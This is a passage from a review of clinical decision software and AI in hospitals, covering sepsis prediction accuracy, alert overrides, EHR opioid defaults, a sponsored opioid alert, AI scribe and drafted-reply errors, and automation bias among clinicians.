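Only 23 of the 181 alerts would be correct. A doctor who dismissed every alert would be right 87% of the time, but would also dismiss the alerts for 23 patients with sepsis. The absence of an alert would not be very reassuring either, because nearly 6% of patients without one would have sepsis, compared with 7% of all patients.

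The model missed 1,709 of 2,552 sepsis cases while sending alerts for 18% of hospital stays, according to the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute.

Epic disputed the study, Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Much of the disagreement was about what counts as sepsis and when it starts. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated them from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, objected that clinicians miss sepsis, so a model trained to match them learns to predict what they already recognize. His team used criteria closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and ignored any score that came after a clinician had acted.

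Researchers often summarize such a model by its AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen patient with the condition a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83 for version 1, and the Michigan team measured 0.63. Patel and colleagues pooled three studies covering more than 900,000 patients and found 0.65, with individual hospitals ranging from 0.54 to 0.72.

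Version 2 is clearly better. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, each of which had first tuned the model to its own patients. Its AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92, and it beat version 1 in all four systems. When the researchers set both versions to catch 60% of cases, 13% to 26% of the patients flagged by version 2 had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for version 1. Because sepsis is uncommon, version 2 still raises roughly three to seven false alarms for every correct one. As of August 2025, 95 organizations with 731 hospitals were using version 2, but more than 100 were still using version 1.

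The result also depends on which definition of sepsis is used. Dutta and colleagues ran version 2 silently at Mass General Brigham, a Boston health system. The AUROC for the same scores was 0.94 under Medicare's definition, 0.89 under the definition most researchers use, and 0.85 under one designed for public health surveillance.

Most of these figures are based on counting each hospital stay as a single test. But a patient who stays four days receives nearly 400 scores, and a clinician may have to respond to many of them. At three Boston-area hospitals, Tuttle and colleagues compared counting by stay with checking repeatedly whether sepsis followed within eight hours. Version 2 produced six false alerts for every true one when counted by stay and 24 when checked repeatedly, and the AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.62. Counting by stay makes performance look better because it leaves out earlier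 false alarms in patients who go on to develop sepsis.

Hospitals often respond by muting repeat alerts. Wong and colleagues recommend this and found that an eight-hour mute greatly reduced the number of alerts. But in Tuttle and colleagues' simulation, the same mute lowered the AUROC to 0.53, little better than chance. An early false alarm can mute the software just when the patient is about to develop sepsis. The hospitals in that study used the generic version of the model, and muting might affect a locally tuned version less. Even so, a hospital should test its mute settings as carefully as its alert threshold.

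Individual clinicians cannot work out on the ward how accurate the alerts are. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that they meet alerts one patient at a time. A nurse who has answered 20 sepsis alerts may have seen two real cases or none, and cannot count the patients the model missed.

### Overrides and alert fatigue

Alert fatigue occurs when clinicians see so many unhelpful alerts that they stop attending to them, including the ones that matter. The usual measure is the override rate. In *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020) reviewed 23 studies of alerts that appear when a doctor orders a drug. Doctors overrode between 46% and 96% of these alerts.

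Many of those overrides were good decisions. Reviewers who checked patients' charts judged 63% to 100% of allergy overrides appropriate, often because the patient had taken the drug before without harm. For interactions between two drugs, the figure ranged from 0% to 95%. Differences in the hospitals' alerts and in the reviewers' standards must each explain part of that range.

A high override rate can mean that the alerts are poor or that doctors are dismissing useful ones. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* examined 382 alerts for drugs whose alerts doctors frequently overrode and found only 7.3% of them clinically relevant, so the software was mostly at fault. *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* looked at warnings about drugs that need care in patients with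 weak kidneys. Doctors overrode 78% of these warnings, and when researchers checked 289 of the overrides, they found only 29% appropriate. The override rates alone would not have shown a manager which hospital needed better alerts and which needed its doctors to pay more attention to them. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* warns against treating an override as a sign of fatigue, inattention or unsafe care.

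*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how repeated false alarms can cause fatigue and make overriding a habit, so that clinicians also dismiss alerts that could have prevented harm. A hospital that adds a useful alert to a hundred useless ones may therefore benefit little from it.

At Mayo, 11 of about 1,500 interruptive alerts accounted for nearly half of all overrides. One prompted doctors to verify the medicines a patient was taking at home. It fired if the doctor reached that step before the pharmacist had finished, and staff overrode it 99% of the time. Several others, including reminders to nurses about discharge planning, existed to satisfy regulators. Staff overrode those 86% of the time, but the hospital believed it had to keep them interruptive.

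Khan and Schnipper's interviews help explain why hospitals keep such alerts. Committee members described preferring too many alerts to too few, distrusting clinicians, and fearing a citation from the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals. Useless alerts take up doctors' and nurses' time, but the committee may have to answer for harm to a patient if there was no alert. One member of the information systems staff called an alert that clinicians accept 20% of the time "a really good" one. The interviews come from one hospital, where most of the clinicians invited did not reply, but Mayo's numbers are consistent with them.

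Better-targeted alerts can help. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* examined warnings for patients whose genes make them slow to break down certain painkillers. Clinicians accepted 1,479 of 2,361 alerts, or 63%. Emergency clinicians accepted 96%, while rheumatologists, who treat arthritis, accepted 43%. Clinicians were also much less likely to accept an alert if the patient had already taken a drug of that type. Another approach is to interrupt clinicians only for serious problems, as AI Consult, an LLM tool in Kenyan clinics, does.

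### Defaults in the order screen

A default is a value the software fills in before the clinician types anything. It requires no response, and changing it is not logged as an override, but it can alter what doctors prescribe.

Juan Carlos Montoy and colleagues tested this with opioid painkillers at two California emergency departments, in San Francisco and Oakland. Becker's Hospital Review's *Opioid prescriptions fall when hospitals lower EHR defaults, study finds* reports that the researchers changed the default number of pills every four weeks between November 2016 and July 2017, while 104 clinicians wrote 4,320 prescriptions. For each extra tablet in the default, clinicians prescribed 0.19 more tablets on average, according to The Hospitalist. At that rate, raising the default from 5 tablets to 20 would add about 2.9 tablets to the average prescription, which matches the direct comparison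 of those two settings reported in ConsultantLive's *altering ehr settings reduces amount prescribed opioids*.

Bachhuber, Nash and colleagues (2021) studied what happened to patients afterwards in *Effect of Changing Electronic Health Record Opioid Analgesic Dispense Quantity Defaults*, a larger trial covering 21,331 patients. They randomly divided 32 primary care sites and four emergency departments in the Bronx into two groups. One group got a default of 10 tablets for new opioid prescriptions, while the other kept the existing settings, usually 30 tablets or a blank field.

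At the sites with the new default, the share of prescriptions for 10 tablets or fewer rose from 38% to 54%. It also rose at the other sites, from 28% to 36%, because doctors were already becoming more cautious about opioids. After adjusting for this and other differences, the researchers estimated that the default raised the share by 7.6 percentage points and reduced prescriptions by an average of 2.1 tablets. Overall, patients did not return significantly more often for opioids, clinic visits or hospital care. In an exploratory analysis, however, repeat prescriptions and emergency visits rose for patients on the more tightly controlled opioids, relative to those on other opioids. A default of 10 tablets may have been too low for some of these patients.

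Montoy said in Medical Xpress' *Opioid prescriptions affected by computer settings* (2020) that changing defaults "preserves physician autonomy". In one sense it does, because a doctor who wants 20 tablets can type 20. He also noted that every EHR in the country already has default settings for opioids, so hospitals that leave them alone are keeping defaults that someone else chose. Hospitals can instead remove the default number. *Reduction in Opioid Prescribing After Removal of Electronic Health Record Defaults* (Lord, Walker and colleagues, 2026) reports that prescribing fell at one emergency department that did so. However, the study had no comparison group, and the Bronx trial shows how much prescribing can fall without any change to the software.

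The objection to default quantities is that doctors cannot resist an influence they have not noticed. A doctor who prescribes 10 tablets because that was the default has exercised less judgement than one who chose 10 after considering the patient's injury. The hospital can answer this objection by telling staff what the default is, why it chose that number and who approved it.

### The alert that a drug company paid for

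Practice Fusion, which supplied an EHR to small US medical practices, agreed in January 2020 to pay $145 million to settle criminal and civil investigations by the Department of Justice. The company admitted that it had asked for and received nearly $1 million from an opioid manufacturer in return for an alert intended to increase prescriptions of extended-release opioids. The manufacturer was Purdue Pharma, the maker of OxyContin, which pleaded guilty later that year to charges that covered the payments.

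From 2016 to 2019, the alert prompted doctors to assess a patient's pain and then offered treatment options that included extended-release opioids. It appeared about 230 million times. According to the Justice Department, Practice Fusion let drug companies help choose the guidelines behind such alerts, set the criteria for when doctors would see them and, in some cases, draft the wording. The opioid company's marketing staff helped design the pain alert.

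Practice Fusion's sponsored reminder about pain care looked like ordinary clinical decision support, so doctors had no reason to discount it. OpenEvidence also takes money from drug companies, but its advertisements appear as advertisements, and doctors can discount them. Practice Fusion's users could still dismiss the reminder, and since it appeared 230 million times, they must have done so very often. At that scale, an alert can repay its sponsor even if it sways only a small fraction of doctors.

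The opioid defaults and the pain alert used the same property of the EHR, one to reduce prescribing and the other to increase it. Doctors could not have told from the screen whose interests a prompt served. Finding out required access to the company's contracts and emails.

### Tools inside the record and tools beside it

A clinician who wants less steering can use a separate tool, such as a chatbot on a phone, which gives them more control but also more work.

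| | Tool inside the EHR | Separate tool |
|---|---|---|
| Access | The hospital switches it on for some or all staff | The clinician opens it, sometimes without the hospital knowing |
| Context | Can draw on the patient's chart, including any errors in it | Has only what the clinician types or uploads |
| Data entry | Little or none, and the result can go straight into a note or order | The clinician describes the case and copies back anything useful |
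| Freedom to ignore | May interrupt, demand a reason and log the answer | The clinician can close it, leaving no trace in the chart |

A doctor who suspects pneumonia and describes the case to an AI tool by hand may mention the cough but overlook the swollen leg that points to a blood clot, and the tool will then reason without it. A tool connected to the chart could find the swelling. It could also raise a problem that nobody had thought to ask about, which a separate tool cannot do. This is a strong reason to put sepsis warnings inside the EHR, because the danger is that staff fail to suspect sepsis, but it matters less when a doctor already has a question. Mount Sinai's arrangement with OpenEvidence falls in between, since doctors can open the tool from the EHR but the company gets no patient data.

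### Which AI the vendor builds in

The more useful it is to integrate AI into the EHR, the more power the EHR's vendor has over which AI clinicians use. The EHR market has become more concentrated since HITECH. *EHRs, iPatients, and Clinician Well-Being* (Ho, Dulas and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that the two largest vendors' combined share rose from 34% in 2012 to 56% in 2021. It adds that large health systems keep choosing those vendors without giving their staff a say in how to customize the software.

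Hundreds of hospitals use Epic's sepsis model, although it may not be the most accurate one available. Wong and colleagues write that version 2 generally scored below the published results for COMPOSER, Sepsis Watch and the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System. Those results come from different hospitals and patients, so the comparison is rough. Convenience is a plausible reason for the model's wide use, because a hospital that already has Epic can switch it on, whereas an outside product needs a contract, a security review and a connection to the EHR.

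Patel and colleagues reviewed 22 studies of Epic's prediction tools. The score for general deterioration performed about as well as Epic had reported, but the tools for sepsis, unplanned readmission and end-of-life care performed worse. For the end-of-life index, Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.89, while the outside studies averaged 0.76. For a tool that predicts missed appointments, the figures were 0.77 and 0.62. Results varied so much between hospitals that the reviewers recommend that hospitals test each tool locally before using it.

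Hospitals do have some control. At Mass General Brigham, Epic fixed the design and inputs of version 2, and the hospital's staff then matched those inputs to their own data and trained the model on about 250,000 local visits. Staff could decide whether to show clinicians the score and at what threshold, but they could not add an input that Epic had left out. Epic's customers can see the full details of how it developed the model, but patients and most outside researchers have to rely on published tests. A committee member at Brigham and Women's described a similar limit on alerts, saying that changing another part of the EHR would sometimes be a better remedy but that the hospital cannot do so.

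Epic now also competes with companies whose products run inside its software, including the makers of the scribes in Rotenstein and colleagues' study. In August 2025, Epic announced its own scribe, built with Microsoft. A built-in scribe may be cheaper and work more smoothly, and a hospital would have one fewer supplier to manage. But Epic controls how easily a rival's scribe can read the chart and file a note, and it now has a reason to make this harder. In December 2025, the attorney general of Texas sued Epic, alleging that it uses its control of patient records to shut out competitors, which Epic denies.

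## Reviewing notes, summaries and messages drafted by AI

When an ambient scribe writes a note, or another tool summarizes a chart or drafts a reply to a patient, the clinician becomes the editor of that text. How much work these tools save depends largely on how thoroughly the clinician checks the draft.

### From conversation to signed record

In Stanford's emergency department, doctors can record a consultation with a phone app connected to the EHR. According to *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*, a draft appears in the chart within minutes, divided into history of the illness, physical examination, results, and assessment and plan. The doctor can combine these parts with other text, and a separate section documents that the patient was notified and that a clinician reviewed the note.

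An AI scribe typically uses speech recognition to produce a transcript, which an LLM then turns into a clinical note. Singapore General Hospital's own scribe, described in *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients*, also identifies the speaker and the language of each word.

An AI scribe can make errors when it transcribes speech or when it writes the note. In *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, cardiologists report that their scribe, working in Dutch, transcribed *pantoprazole*, a stomach medicine, as *plantenzorg* ("plant care"), an error that a reader would notice. SmarterArticles' *The Third Listener* (2026) describes a test consultation in which a clinician suggested a rigid thumb splint and then chose a wrist brace instead. The scribe's note recorded the splint as applied, in a sentence that looked normal.

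When the clinician signs the draft, it becomes part of the permanent record. Colleagues and insurers then read it as the clinician's own account, and the clinician may be liable for its errors. The cardiologists write that the clinician "remains fully responsible for what is signed". The reasoning is that the clinician, unlike the software, examined the patient and can vouch for the note's accuracy. A signature shows that the clinician accepted the text, but not how closely they read it. Henry (2026), in *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts*, reports that in 2026 the American Medical Association adopted a policy that "highly recommended" training in the benefits and harms of AI-generated documents before clinicians use AI in the record.

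### What the scribe trials found

Three randomized trials from 2025 and 2026 measured time and burnout. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, assigned 238 physicians in 14 specialties to Microsoft's DAX Copilot, to Nabla or to no scribe for two months. *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) describes a Wisconsin trial that gave Abridge's scribe to 66 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in three waves, with those still waiting as the comparison group. In *Comparing ambient scribes* (2026), Chowdhury, Casey and colleagues had 160 volunteers at Duke try two products in turn.

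| Trial | Time writing notes | Burnout |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 9.5% less with Nabla than without a scribe; no clear change with DAX Copilot | Somewhat better scores with both products |
| Wisconsin | About 20 minutes less per eight-hour day | Clinicians with high work exhaustion fell from 56% to 35% |
| Duke | One product saved about 3 minutes a day more than the other | Fell with both products |

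The Los Angeles physicians used their scribes in only about 30% of visits, which probably reduced the average saving. In Wisconsin, the typical participant used the scribe for 71% of notes. Work outside clinic hours also fell there, by about 11 minutes a day, but after the researchers removed extreme readings, the drop could have been due to chance. Professional fulfillment, one of the trial's two main outcomes, did not rise significantly either, according to Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial*.

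The burnout results are encouraging but less reliable than the time measurements. Participants knew they had a scribe and rated their own exhaustion, so enthusiasm for a new tool may have led them to report less of it. Neither the Duke study nor the larger *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* had a comparison group without a scribe. In the larger study, the share of clinicians reporting burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days.

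If scribes do relieve burnout, the time they save is probably not the main reason. In the five-center study, scribes saved about 13 minutes. Rebecca Mishuris, its senior author, says in Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in EHR Documentation Time* that such modest savings are unlikely to explain the whole change. Clinicians interviewed after the Wisconsin trial described less mental strain and more attention to the patient. A doctor who doesn't have to type while listening may be less tired at the end of the day, even if the day is no shorter.

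### Errors in AI-drafted notes

On a five-point scale, the Los Angeles physicians reported finding clinically significant inaccuracies "occasionally" with both products. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* reports significant errors in about 5% of rated notes. During a two-month pilot in 2024, 31 physicians used a scribe for 7,545 notes, rated 356 of them for wrongly included material, omissions, invented material and bias, and found significant errors in 19. If the other notes were similar, the pilot produced about 400 drafts with a significant error. A few of the errors the physicians found could have caused serious harm if nobody had corrected them.

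Those ratings came from the doctors using the notes, who could report only the errors they noticed. Sebastian Fox and colleagues searched more systematically in *One note in three* (2026). They ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes and recorded 618 verified findings, although several could describe the same error.

The US Veterans Health Administration compared notes that 11 AI scribes and 18 human note takers wrote from recordings of the same five simulated visits. Raters scored the notes without knowing who or what had written them, and the human notes scored higher in every case. The gap was widest for a patient with back pain, where the human notes scored 43.8 out of 50 and the AI notes scored 20.3, according to HealthDay's *ACP* (2026). Of the ten qualities the raters assessed, the AI scribes fell furthest behind on thoroughness.

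Some of the recordings were deliberately difficult. Two included accented speech, one had background noise, and in another the patient and clinician wore masks, according to NEJM Clinician. In TechTarget's *AI scribe note quality under question as adoption grows*, Rebecca Andrews, a physician who was not involved in the research, points out that real clinics have all of these conditions and that the errors would disproportionately affect patients with strong accents. She also describes a scribe that recorded a patient as a vegetarian after the patient said she could try eating more meat for protein.

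Error rates can also change after a hospital tests a scribe. Afshar and Baumann point out that the vendor controls the software and may update it without notice, so the scribe in week 15 of a trial may not work as it did in week 2. A clinician who has learned where one version makes errors may check the wrong places after an update.

### AI-drafted replies to patients

Clinicians leave most AI-drafted replies unused. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers several health systems that gave staff these drafts. Staff used 12% of them in one study, 17.5% in a second and 20% in a third. In the second study, clinicians sent only 2.6% of the drafts with little or no editing.

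Staff leave many AI-drafted replies unused, partly because many patient messages need no reply. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) analyzed the electronic health record logs of 75 health professionals in New York. The software drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that staff never answered. Staff used 19.4% of the drafts.

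AI drafts have a small effect on the time clinicians spend on messages. In New York, they cut the time spent on each message by about 7%, or 20 seconds, but TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* notes that reviewing and editing might cancel out the gain. In one study that Hu and colleagues reviewed, physicians with access to drafts spent more time reading, spent no less time replying, and sent longer replies. Another found no change in reading or writing time, yet clinicians reported a lower workload and less exhaustion. As with scribes, the relief may come from having a draft to start from.

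In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) estimated how much of an AI draft a clinician would keep. They compared drafts, sentence by sentence, with replies that clinicians had written to the same messages. About 20% of the draft from Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best commercial model they tested, matched the clinician's reply, and those matches covered 43% of what the clinician wanted to say. Combining the two measures, they estimated that the best models would reduce editing by 25% to 26%.

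Even when the researchers used one clinician's reply as a draft for another, it reduced editing by only 24%. Clinicians differ so much in what they tell patients that a good draft may still need rewriting. Models without special prompting or training tended to give an answer where a clinician would have asked a question first. They asked about symptoms in 2% of drafts, compared with 36% of clinicians' replies, and offered a medical assessment in 89%, compared with 34% for clinicians.

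Drafts from newer models may need less correction. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (2026), clinicians compared drafts from Epic's built-in tool with drafts from two hospital-managed models. Across 51 messages, they rated the drafts from the hospital-managed models higher and expected them to need less editing. The differences were largest for completeness and empathy and smaller for correctness, and clinicians still had occasional concerns about the advice.

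### Doctors reviewing drafts with planted errors

Low use of drafts might suggest that clinicians are choosy. But when Joshua Biro and colleagues tested how well doctors catch errors in drafts, most of them missed dangerous ones. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes their 2025 simulation, in which 20 primary care physicians reviewed and edited 18 drafted replies. Four of the drafts contained a significant error:

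- a misspelled medication name
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination
- a failure to recognize urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply about a stomach virus to the parent of a child with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes

At least 65% of the 20 physicians missed each error in the four AI drafts, and 35% to 45% sent each faulty draft unedited. Only five caught the ketoacidosis, and only one corrected all four drafts. Afterwards, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% believed the drafts were safe to use.

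The researchers suggest that the 14 sound drafts made the physicians less attentive, a form of automation bias. If so, more accurate drafts could make the remaining errors harder to catch. The patients were fictional, and doctors might take more care with real ones, though they would also have a full inbox and less time. Because every message came with a draft, the simulation does not measure how many of the same dangers the physicians would have missed without one.

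### Why checking can take as long as writing

Omissions are harder to notice than wrong statements because they don't appear in the draft. To find them, a clinician has to go back to the source, which may be the patient's message, the chart or their own memory of the visit. The draft about a stomach virus might look reasonable to someone who had only skimmed the parent's message. To catch the error, the physician had to read the message closely and think about what could be wrong with the child, which is most of the work of writing a reply.

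*For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, also concludes that omissions may be especially hard to spot. It cites a simulation in which clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each AI-drafted note. In another simulation, *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, an AI scribe cut the share of the visit spent on documentation from 36.3% to 11.2%. But visits were not significantly shorter, and clinicians had to spend extra time reviewing and editing.

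The effort of checking a draft also depends on what it has to be checked against. A doctor who reviews a scribe's note straight after the visit can compare it with a fresh memory, but one who signs 20 notes in the evening remembers less of each conversation. Fully checking a summary of a week in hospital could mean rereading a week of entries by other people, which is the task the summary was supposed to replace.

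In *Editing with AI*, Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025) timed nine eye surgeons in India as they answered common questions about cataract surgery. Writing an answer from scratch took 52 seconds on average, while reviewing an AI draft, and editing it if needed, took 28. But the surgeons edited only 34 of the 144 drafts, and those averaged 50 seconds, about as long as writing from scratch. The unedited drafts must have averaged about 21 seconds, so nearly all the time saved came from answers the surgeons accepted unchanged.

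Some of those answers were not what the surgeon would have said. One surgeon would have told patients to wait two weeks before washing their hair, but he left in the draft's advice of one week because the draft was "not completely wrong". This may be harmless, and a hospital might welcome more consistent advice, but the software's default had replaced the surgeon's judgement in a message sent under his name.

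In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), three physicians reviewed 24 AI-drafted reports on how well patients with long-term conditions were following their treatment. Each section appeared beside charts of the patient's data to make checking easier, and the physicians felt obliged to check everything. They changed only about 8% of the content and found no errors that threatened safety, but they rated the time saved at 4.79 on a ten-point scale where 5 meant no different from writing the report themselves.

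Zhang and colleagues call this an "accountability paradox". The physicians were accountable for the whole report but could not know whether a draft was accurate until they checked it. The pilot was tiny and relied on the physicians' impressions of time, but the explanation fits the other evidence. In Biro's simulation, most physicians missed serious errors in the drafts, and 80% said the drafts reduced their mental workload. Those who checked everything in the Zhang study saved little or no time.

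Zhang and colleagues propose that software should show a confidence rating for each part of a draft, so that physicians can check selectively. This could help with doubtful statements but would do less for omissions, because a sentence that the software left out has no rating.

Hospitals cannot easily tell from the amount of editing whether clinicians are checking AI drafts properly. In the 31-physician pilot, the typical physician changed 9% of a draft's words, but individual averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. A physician who changes 2% may be getting good drafts or may hardly be reading them.

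### How an uncorrected error spreads

Patients in England have found serious errors in their own records. One patient's MRI report mentioned "null demyelination", meaning the scan showed no damage to the protective coating around the nerves. An AI tool recorded that the patient had demyelination, which is associated with multiple sclerosis, according to Digital Trends' *UK health advocates warn AI transcription tools could put patients at risk*. Healthwatch England, a patient watchdog, reported this case and others in which drug names were confused. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, reports that 27 AI scribes are in use and that none is regulated as a medical device.

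If the patient had not noticed, the next doctor would have had little reason to doubt a signed diagnosis and might have copied it into another note. *How to Teach Good EHR Documentation and Deflate Bloated Chart Notes* (Frayha, 2025) cites an estimate that half the text of a typical note in 2020 came from earlier notes, up from a third in 2015. A physician seeing ten patients a day might have to review at least 85 pages of notes. Few physicians would have time to trace a diagnosis back to the original scan, and its repetition across several notes would look like confirmation.

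An error in a patient's chart would also affect the AI tools that read it. If a note wrongly recorded demyelination, a chart summary could list it among the patient's conditions, and an LLM diagnostic assistant connected to the record could then treat numbness in the patient's hand as a symptom of it. The doctor reviewing that suggestion would find support for it in the chart. Checking the AI's output against the record works only if the record is right, and clinicians increasingly write the record with AI.

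Patients are a useful safeguard, since they know what they said and often what the doctor told them. US patients have a right to free electronic access to their health information. But to get an error corrected, they have to read and understand the notes, then persuade someone to make the change.

### Longer notes and billing

AI scribes can also make later clinicians spend a little more time reading, even as they save time for the clinician who signs the note. *AI scribe use associated with reduced documentation time but longer clinical notes* (Wong, 2026) summarizes a study in which clinicians spent modestly less time on documentation but produced longer notes. Messages that begin as AI drafts also tend to be longer. In the cataract study, answers that the surgeons wrote themselves averaged 90 characters, while those that began as AI drafts averaged more than 330. When the surgeons edited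 a draft directly, they deleted material more often than they added or reworded it.

There is less evidence about billing. The Wisconsin trial scored how well the diagnoses in 6,110 notes matched the final bill, using professional coders as the standard. Notes written with the scribe scored 6.87 out of 10, and the others scored 5.94. Better agreement could mean that bills were more accurate, but the score does not measure whether they were higher, as insurers fear. Separately, the health system saved $4.4 million by cutting the number of clinicians using remote human scribes from 250 to 35.

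### Human-written notes contain errors too

Supporters of AI drafts can fairly reply that clinicians' own notes are an imperfect standard. Frayha describes templates that fill in a physical examination whether or not the clinician performed it. Doctors writing from memory also leave things out. One of the eye surgeons said that when answering from scratch, "I always thought 'Am I forgetting something?'"

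Direct comparisons of human and AI drafts give mixed results. The human note takers in the veterans' study clearly did better than the AI scribes. *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* compared summaries of 100 hospital stays and found that the two kinds were similar in quality and that reviewers preferred them equally. The AI summaries were more likely to contain errors, but few of those errors seemed likely to cause much harm.

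Both of those studies compared AI text with human text, but in practice the alternative to a clinician's own writing is usually an AI draft that a clinician has reviewed. The cataract study compared those two options. Other surgeons, who did not know how each answer had been produced, rated as harmful 14 of the 144 answers written from scratch and seven of those that began as AI drafts the answering surgeons could edit directly. The reviewed drafts also scored higher for accuracy and completeness. The questions were common ones about a routine operation, with no individual chart to consult, so a draft was unlikely to omit a fact about the patient. The advantage might not hold for a message like the one from the parent of the child with ketoacidosis.

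## How clinicians respond to correct and incorrect AI advice

A clinician reviewing a diagnosis or treatment suggested by an AI tool can err by accepting bad advice or by rejecting good advice. A measure that reduces one error can increase the other.

### Four outcomes of advice

| | Clinician follows the advice | Clinician rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | The patient benefits from it | The patient loses the benefit, unless the clinician's own choice is as good |
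| Advice is wrong | The AI's error reaches the patient | The clinician stops the error, but may still choose badly |

Automation bias leads clinicians to follow wrong advice. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, in which they reject an algorithm's advice even when it is more accurate than their own judgement.

Like an override rate, an overall agreement rate can hide both mistakes. Suppose a tool is right in 80 cases out of 100, and three doctors each follow its advice 80 times:

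| | Right advice followed (of 80) | Wrong advice followed (of 20) | Agreement | Mistakes about the advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor A | 80 | 0 | 80% | 0 |
| Doctor B | 70 | 10 | 80% | 20 |
| Doctor C | 60 | 20 | 80% | 40 |

Doctor A makes no mistakes, Doctor B makes as many as someone who accepts all the advice, and Doctor C makes twice as many as Doctor B. Researchers cannot distinguish the doctors by their agreement rate, but they can by using cases with known answers and planting errors in the advice.

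### Following wrong advice

In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues showed that a wrong suggestion can strongly sway a radiologist. They asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated it. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build confidence in the AI, and made 12 of the other 40 wrong.

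*Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 80% of the time when the AI's suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%, so even they were wrong more often than right after an incorrect suggestion. The experiment does not show how often radiologists make these errors in practice, because the simulated tool was wrong far more often than real ones are and no patient's care depended on the readings.

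Clinicians can also overlook abnormalities that the AI fails to flag. The same review describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI had failed to flag, their median sensitivity was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The study was small, and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors, but the results suggest that an unmarked image can reassure a reader who would otherwise have kept looking.

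In another experiment covered by the review, the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether it was attributed to an AI or to a human expert. Warning doctors about AI in particular may therefore miss part of the problem, which is how people use advice when they are unsure.

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested LLM advice on 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in AI literacy, including how to evaluate an LLM's output critically. Between June and August 2025, each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half the physicians saw the original recommendations, and the other half saw versions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

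Physicians who received the original advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those who received the flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points. Their first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with the original advice and 76.1% with the flawed advice.

These averages include three cases in which both groups received sound advice. If the planted errors affected only the other three, the gap on those cases was about 23 points. The effect on physicians who read the flawed advice may have been larger because, according to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT.

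The 20-hour course did not prevent automation bias, but the trial cannot show whether training reduces it, because all 44 physicians had taken the course. It is also unclear whether the flawed advice was worse than no advice, since no group worked without AI.

### Rejecting correct advice

People often lose confidence in an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even if its forecasts are still better than their own. *The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo* summarizes research on this aversion and on the opposite tendency, to give an algorithm's advice more weight than a person's. Aversion depends on the task, the user's expertise and their experience of errors. Giving people even slight control over an imperfect algorithm can reduce their aversion, so doctors who can adjust an AI tool's advice may be more willing to use the tool.

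In medicine, the evidence of aversion is mostly indirect. Doctors override many sound drug alerts, but they may do so out of fatigue or haste rather than distrust. In a trial where access to GPT-4 barely improved physicians' diagnostic scores, the researchers suggested that some participants had dismissed correct advice that contradicted their first impression, but they did not test that explanation.

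Another possible example comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, studied software that draws a box around suspected polyps (growths in the bowel lining). With the software on, less experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 39.5% of colonoscopies, up from 31.9%. Experienced doctors did not improve. The researchers suggest that these doctors may have been averse to the tool, and report that some doctors found its sound signal especially disturbing. But the experienced doctors may already have been finding most of these polyps.

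### How clinicians steer the AI

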